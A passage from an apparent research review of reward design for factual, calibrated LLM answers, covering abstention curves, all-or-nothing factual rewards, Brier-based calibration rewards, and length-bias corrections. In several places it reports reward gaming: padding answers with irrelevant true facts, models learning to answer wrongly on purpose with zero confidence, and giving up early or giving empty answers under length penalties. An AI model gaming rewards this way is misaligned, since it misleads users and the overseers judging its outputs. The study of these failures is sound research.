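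The remedy is to plot the error rate among answered questions against the share of questions answered. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of trading errors against rejected cases to work by Chow in 1970. The original model answers every question and gives each answer a confidence score. The team then discards the least confident answers, a few at a time, and recalculates the error rate after each cut. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises the curve by the area under it and the error rates at 80% and 90% of questions answered.

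A model trained to abstain is a single point on this plot. If the point lies on the original model's curve, training has achieved only what discarding unsure answers would have. If it lies below the curve, the model has improved. Zhang and colleagues also show where an improvement comes from:

$$\text{errors after} = \text{errors before} - (\text{corrected} - \text{broken}) - \text{withheld}$$

"Corrected" counts wrong answers that became right, "broken" counts right answers that became wrong, and "withheld" counts wrong answers that the model replaced with an abstention. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 30 questions, 25 of which it used to get wrong, and corrected answers outnumber broken ones by 5. That leaves $40 - 5 - 25 = 10$ errors. If discarding the original model's 30 least confident answers would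 also have removed 25 errors, leaving 15, then the trained model is no better at choosing what to decline, and its advantage comes entirely from the 5 net corrections.

They found a similar result with TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues that gives zero for abstaining. Averaged over nine combinations of model and benchmark, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong. Filtering the original model's answers with a good confidence estimate reached 84.6%. With a weak estimate, the filter reached only 59.5%, and a curve based on those scores would have made TruthRL look much better at abstaining.

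### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy answers questions about medicines. Before training, a typical answer makes 40 claims, of which 28 are supported, so its precision is 70%. After training, it makes 10 claims, of which 9 are supported, so its precision is 90%. Assume that all 10 were among the original 40.

It has therefore dropped 19 supported claims and 11 unsupported ones. If claims of the same kind count equally, this is an improvement only if an unsupported claim does more than $19/11$ (about 1.7) times as much harm as a supported one does good.

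Next, the team asks the trained policy a direct question about each of the 19 supported claims, several times each, to find out which ones it can still state. To find out which claims readers need, the team asks pharmacists who haven't seen any of the answers to list what a good answer must include.

| The 19 dropped claims | Reader needed it | Reader didn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reliably gets it right when asked | 8 | 5 |
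| Policy doesn't | 2 | 4 |

Of the 19 omitted claims, eight were knowledge that someone needed, and five could be cut without harm. Omitting the other six looks like proper caution, because the original model had probably guessed them, but for two of these the answer should tell the reader that something is missing.

The team can also check the original model's 10 most confident claims. If 9 are supported, training has only made the policy stop sooner. If only 7 are, the policy has become better at identifying which of its claims are right.

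None of this shows that the judge is to blame. To test that, the team deletes the eight withheld claims from the original answers and scores the shortened answers with the training judge. If the scores stay the same or rise, the judge gave the policy no reason to keep the claims. If they fall clearly, the cause may lie elsewhere, such as short example answers used earlier in training. The most convincing test is to repeat the training with a smaller error penalty and see whether the eight claims return, but this requires a second training run.

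### How much an answer ought to contain

The result of that example depends on the pharmacists' list, and no test can show that the list is right. Deletion tests have the same problem, because someone has to decide which claims are irrelevant.

People and models disagree about how much a fact matters. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of each medical fact, the models agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.18). Two graders using a written guide reached 0.66. The guide made the grades more consistent, but writing it still required choosing a standard, and the team accepts that a concise note can legitimately leave out facts from the conversation.

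Human votes don't settle the question either. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people preferred the better of two answers 70.3% of the time when it was usually also the longer one, and 43.7% of the time after the researchers reversed the lengths. People may prefer longer answers, or shortening the better answers may have removed what made them better. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

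Fixed targets, such as the number of claims that VeriScore requires for full recall, are no more objective. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many questions have no defined expected length, and recommends stating the length in the question. That works for a benchmark, but someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen and warfarin rarely says how much they want to know. A patient with a headache needs a different answer from a nurse checking a prescription.

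## Training changes that restore the value of content

When an audit shows that a judge rewards saying less, developers can change the reward or repair the judge. Researchers have tried both, and most of the remedies work to some extent. But each can cause a new problem, sometimes the opposite of the one it fixes.

### Paying for coverage

F1@K discourages omission by giving points for content, but if nobody has listed what an answer should contain, padding can raise the score more than correcting a mistake. With $K = 20$, an answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.60. Replacing the wrong claim with a right one raises the score to 0.67, while adding ten true but irrelevant facts instead raises it to 0.95.

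During training, a judge can check each answer against a list of the points that a good answer to that question must include, so irrelevant facts earn no reward. The reward still needs a term for precision, because Ryu and colleagues' models wrote long answers with unnecessary or false content when trained on coverage alone. A checklist also doesn't help much if the judge is lenient, and Fan and Yoon found that judges often award points for generic statements.

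Asking a judge to reward good answers in general is a poor substitute. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on an LLM judge's ratings of overall quality from 0 to 10. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1, because the judge gave more weight to elaborate detail. After training, 65.4% of the claims in the model's long answers were wrong, up from 61.9%.

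### An all-or-nothing reward

In Chen and colleagues' own method, the binary retrieval-augmented reward, software retrieves passages for each answer from web pages that the team collected before training. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then compares the whole answer with the passages. The answer earns 1 point if the passages contradict nothing in it and 0 otherwise. A KL penalty also discourages the policy from moving far from the original model.

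The table compares this with a graded reward based on VeriScore, the judge that counts supported claims. The ten usefulness tests include AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which an LLM judge compares the model's answers with a baseline's. Others test reasoning, coding and knowledge.

| Qwen3-8B | Before | Graded reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
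| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| Average of ten usefulness tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The answers got shorter almost entirely by losing claims that were wrong or unsupported by the evidence. The team didn't check whether the remaining correct claims were the ones readers needed, though the steady AlpacaEval score suggests that the answers were still useful.

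After training, the model answered "I don't know" to short questions much more often, mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong. Chen and colleagues' figures for PopQA, a set of factual questions, imply that abstentions rose by about 47 percentage points while right answers fell by about 2, so only about 5% of the extra abstentions replaced a right answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the share was about 18%. When told to make its best guess, the trained model was as accurate on both sets as it had been before training, so training hadn't reduced its ability to answer.

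### Why the content survived

This result is surprising because the reward favours declining to answer. An answer with ten claims, each with an independent 97% chance of passing, earns 0.74 points on average, while "I don't know" earns a full point. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would decline every question it might get wrong.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the policy that best balances a reward against a KL penalty:

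$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With an all-or-nothing reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every error-free answer by the same factor, so short error-free answers gain no advantage over long ones. If $\beta$ is small, the ideal policy is the original model with its faulty answers filtered out.

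Filtering still favours short answers somewhat, because they are more often free of errors. Suppose 90% of the original model's answers are long and 10% are short, and that 20% of the long answers and 80% of the short ones contain no errors. Filtering raises the share of short answers from 10% to 31%, but most answers are still long.

The all-or-nothing reward also gives a model no reason to pad a faulty answer. Adding five safe facts to an answer with 5 supported claims out of 10 raises its precision from 50% to 67%, but the all-or-nothing reward stays at zero until the model removes every detected error. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained on the graded reward increasingly produced irrelevant facts and trivially true high-level statements.

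Wang, Yang and colleagues also used an all-or-nothing reward, and their models covered far fewer of the required points after training. One difference is that their judge penalised any unsupported claim, whereas Chen and colleagues' judge penalised only contradictions. This could matter a great deal, because in the human check of VeriScore's claims, search results seldom contradicted the claims they failed to support. A judge that penalises only contradictions doesn't penalise true but obscure details, or false claims that none of the retrieved passages mention.

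The method depends on a well-chosen KL penalty. In one comparison with $\beta = 0.001$, the policy began giving brief, uninformative answers, which lowered its AlpacaEval score. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. In the main experiments, the team used 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for a 4-billion-parameter model, so developers probably have to tune $\beta$ for each model. The team also stopped training if any usefulness test fell by more than 10%, which would have helped preserve the scores in the table.

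### Scoring stated confidence

A model that isn't sure of an answer can still give it and say how sure it is. This is useful to readers only if the stated confidence is honest. A proper scoring rule gives honest confidence the best score on average. The best known is the Brier score, $(q - a)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

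In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduce reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts the Brier score from the usual point for a right answer. The reward is $a - (q-a)^2$, where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
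|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both bluffing and excessive hedging lower the average reward. If the model honestly reports its chance $p$ of being right, its average reward is $p^2$, so it always does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Even an answer with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average, more than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer with no confidence.

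Without the point for a right answer, this reward would favor deliberate errors. Under the Brier score alone, an honest 70% answer loses 0.21 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence loses nothing. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models in particular may learn to answer wrongly on purpose. They also show that adding the point doesn't fix the problem for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score, for example, subtracts $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Even with the point, an honest 50% answer would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberate error with 0% confidence.

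The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the Brier term, once on HotpotQA, which has questions about supplied paragraphs, and once on mathematics. For two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model's answers with 90% stated confidence are right 60% of the time, the error for that group is 0.30.

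| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy without → with Brier term | Calibration error without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 |

Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. But a calibration error of 0.21 or 0.25 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Low calibration error also doesn't mean that the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, since a model that always stated its average accuracy would have an error of zero. On HotpotQA, right answers had higher stated confidence than wrong ones in about 69% of comparisons, where chance would give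 50%.

Calibration improved further when the model was given worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before the mathematics training, but accuracy on the other sets fell to 43.8%.

RLCR lets the reader decide how much risk to accept. A reader who sees "60%" can accept the answer for a pub quiz and reject it for a drug dose, whereas a reward for abstaining trains the model to apply one confidence threshold to every question. But RLCR's scoring rule can still reward vague answers. If a grader accepted "autumn" as someone's birth date, a model 95% sure of the season and 60% sure of the exact date would earn 0.90 on average for giving the season and 0.36 for giving the date. Damani and colleagues avoided this on HotpotQA by requiring an exact match with the reference answer.

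### Confidence in long answers

A long answer makes many claims, so a single number can't describe its reliability. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead scored what a reader would conclude from the text.

Band and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write several paragraphs on the same topic. Another model, Claude 2, combined these into one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If most of the samples made the same claim, for example, the combined paragraph would state it with high confidence. The researchers then trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly.

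In the reinforcement learning that followed, a simulated reader used only the new paragraph to assign a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, with a KL penalty to limit drift. A probability of 75% gives a reward of −0.29, and 10% gives −2.30. Leaving out the right answer is worse, because the reader then gives it no probability. The reward therefore penalises both bluffing and omission. The logarithmic score is safe here because the question is fixed, so the model can't earn points by choosing an answer it knows is wrong.

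The team compared this model with one trained only to include the right answer.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary → calibrated | Calibration error, ordinary → calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated readers | 63.3% → 64.7% | 0.37 → 0.11 |
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% → 60.1% | 0.40 → 0.12 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9% → 46.8% | 0.60 → 0.27 |

The gain in accuracy on biographies partly reflects a weakness in the method. Band and colleagues noticed that their calibrated models made a higher share of less precise claims, which still count as correct. In one example, the ordinary model correctly listed silicon, germanium and arsenic as metalloids, elements with properties of both metals and nonmetals. The calibrated model's answer gave "metalloids" a 70% chance of being the right term and expressed uncertainty about which elements belonged to the group. The training reward depended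 on one question per paragraph, so it gave little incentive to be specific about anything else.

### Taking length out of the judge

If a reward model favours long answers, developers can try to separate length from quality. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model two outputs and trained the sum of the two to predict human preferences. Extra terms in the training loss pushed one output to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The researchers then discarded the length output and trained the policy on the other.

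The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When people had preferred the shorter answer, the ordinary reward model scored it higher 39.3% of the time and the new one 45.4%, which is still worse than chance. GPT-4 rated policies trained with the new reward model higher than other policies of the same average length, but only from about 210 tokens upwards (the starting model averaged 220).

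Removing all correlation between reward and length also removes some credit for information. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, tried to keep that credit by editing length and content separately. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, either changing the length while keeping the meaning or making the content worse at the same length, for example by removing details.

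Next, they tested whether a reward model changed its preference when only length changed. For 47% of the pairs, it did so in most of the rewritten comparisons, and they counted these pairs as biased. They then used the biased pairs to create two kinds of example for training a new reward model. In the first kind, the longer answer in a pair is cut to the length of the other answer and loses to it. In the second, an answer beats an equally long version of itself with worse content, which directly trains the reward model to penalize missing details.

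They tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval, along with their own version of ODIN.

| Reward model | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
| Ordinary | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| Causal method | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

ODIN and the causal method both halved the length of answers, but only the causal method made them better. ODIN's low win rate shows that a length correction can reward brevity at the expense of quality, although the ODIN tested was a rebuilt version on a different, smaller model.

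The causal method's reward model is less impressive than its policy. It chose the better answer only 50.6% of the time on a general benchmark, which is about chance. The labelling also relies on a risky assumption that if shortening an answer reverses the reward model's preference, the answer had won only because of its length. But if the rewrite removed something important, the rival may rightly beat the shortened version, and the reward model learns to undervalue the original. The team reduced this risk by using a classifier to check that the rewrites kept the meaning.

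### From a bias towards length to a bias towards brevity

Correcting for length can go too far, as it did in several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. Lamparth and colleagues found the same problem in a published correction that estimates how reward rises with length across a whole set of answers and subtracts that trend.

On AlpacaEval, this correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, all four of the newer reward models then favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias. Best-of-N selection and GRPO only compare answers to the same question, so training can push towards brevity even when the overall correlation is near zero. On school mathematics, the same correction left all five reward models favouring longer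 answers.

Lamparth and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward that subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, repeating each run four times. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions dropped from 56% to 41%, while average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the changes.

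Hedges add words, and reward models tend to penalize them anyway, so they are easy to cut. The shorter answers were therefore more confident as well as less accurate, which shows that one form of saying less (brevity) can increase while another (hedging) decreases. A team that tracked only length would have called this training a success. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported data to rule out such a side effect. They recommend training policies from at least two different starting models and measuring accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy in the results.

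Fein and colleagues propose a correction that can reduce a reward model's bias towards either longer or shorter answers. They average the model's internal activations over long answers and over short ones, and treat the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. Removing that direction narrowed the score gap between concise and padded correct answers, both in the old reward model that favoured padding and in newer ones that penalised it. The same method, applied to hedging, made reward models score hedged answers higher when they had misidentified the right answer, and direct answers higher when they had identified it correctly. Lamparth and colleagues later tested the length correction with best-of-N selection, and it improved results for four of the five reward models but worsened them for the fifth.

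### Length penalties on reasoning

Developers also penalise length to reduce the compute that reasoning takes, which can greatly reduce accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test in which Llama 3.2 1B received 1 point for a right answer and lost 0.005 points per token. The last column applies that formula to the GSM8K results, without the KL penalty.

| Training step | Accuracy | Average tokens | Average reward |
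|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.21 |

The model's average reward rose even though it got a third fewer answers right. Under this formula, a 100-token solution is worth writing only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right, and a 200-token solution is never worth writing. On a harder set, the model started at 15.3% accuracy with 97.3 tokens per solution, for an average reward of −0.33, which is lower than it would have earned by writing nothing.

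A flat penalty hurts accuracy most on hard problems. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that penalizing every step equally severely reduced accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam. Its method, which varies the penalty from step to step, cut average length from 4,676 tokens to 3,486 without reducing accuracy.

Another option is to compare lengths only among right answers. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a reward that penalizes a right answer for being longer than the other right answers to the same problem, with a larger penalty on easy problems. Shortening a wrong answer earns nothing. But an answer that exceeds the maximum length gets −1, while a wrong answer within the limit gets 0, so giving up early on a very hard problem can still earn a higher reward than continuing.

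Reasoning can be shortened without making it worse. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, used the simplest length penalty, cutting responses off at a fixed length, and attributed earlier losses of accuracy to poor reinforcement learning. With several changes to the training algorithm, its method shortened responses by more than 70% and was more accurate than every earlier method in its comparison. An advantage of a fixed limit is that it doesn't reward shortening a response that already fits. The original length probably matters too, because reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, many of them unnecessary, whereas a 78-token solution to a mathematics problem has little to cut.

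### Which remedies work together

Researchers have tested some of these remedies in combination. Several experiments combined rewards for precision, detail and relevance, with mixed effects on coverage. Chen and colleagues combined the all-or-nothing reward with a KL penalty and early stopping, and the comparison of KL strengths shows that the penalty was essential. Damani and colleagues combined rewards for accuracy and calibration with explicit reasoning about uncertainty. Both parts helped, but the reward mattered more. Kim and colleagues trained on their two kinds of example together and didn't report how much each contributed.

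None of these studies combined a checklist of required points with either a reward for honest confidence or the all-or-nothing reward. Both combinations would be worth trying, because a checklist addresses omission and the two rewards address false or overconfident claims. The table also includes four remedies from the experiments on step judges, factual claims, whole answers and critics.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Known side effect |
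|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist plus precision | Omission | Ryu and colleagues: 68.0% win rate, against 10.6% for coverage alone | Lenient judges give credit for generic statements |
| Detail and relevance terms | Short or off-topic answers | *Learning to Reason for Factuality*: more supported claims and a win rate just above 50% | Extra claims can miss the required points |
| All-or-nothing factual reward with KL penalty | False claims and padding | Chen and colleagues: wrong claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, with little change in usefulness | Brief, empty answers if the KL penalty is too weak |
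| Brier score plus accuracy (RLCR) | Guessing and overconfidence | Damani and colleagues: calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03 | Calibration is much weaker on unfamiliar tasks |
| Linguistic calibration | Confident errors in long answers | Band and colleagues: calibration error fell from 0.40 to 0.12 with human readers | More imprecise claims |
| Separate output for length | Padding | *ODIN*: correlation with length fell from 0.42 to 0.01 | Shorter, worse answers in a later test |
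| Separate edits to length and content | Padding and missing detail | Kim and colleagues: higher win rate at half the length | Reward model near chance on a general benchmark |
| Length limits on reasoning | Unnecessary reasoning | *DLER*: over 70% shorter with good accuracy | Per-token penalties can cause large losses of accuracy |
| Minimum-based credit plus some true answers | Empty replies to step judges | Cheng and colleagues: stable training with true answers for 10% of problems | Endless repetition when step scores had too much weight |
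| Retraining on counterfactual pairs | Preference for vagueness | Bharadwaj and colleagues: 30-point drop in preference for vague answers | Overcorrection on lists and sycophancy |
| Checks on a critic's complaints | Invented faults | Shao and colleagues: average rating of the critic's complaints rose from 0.85 to 0.96 | Little reason to list every fault |
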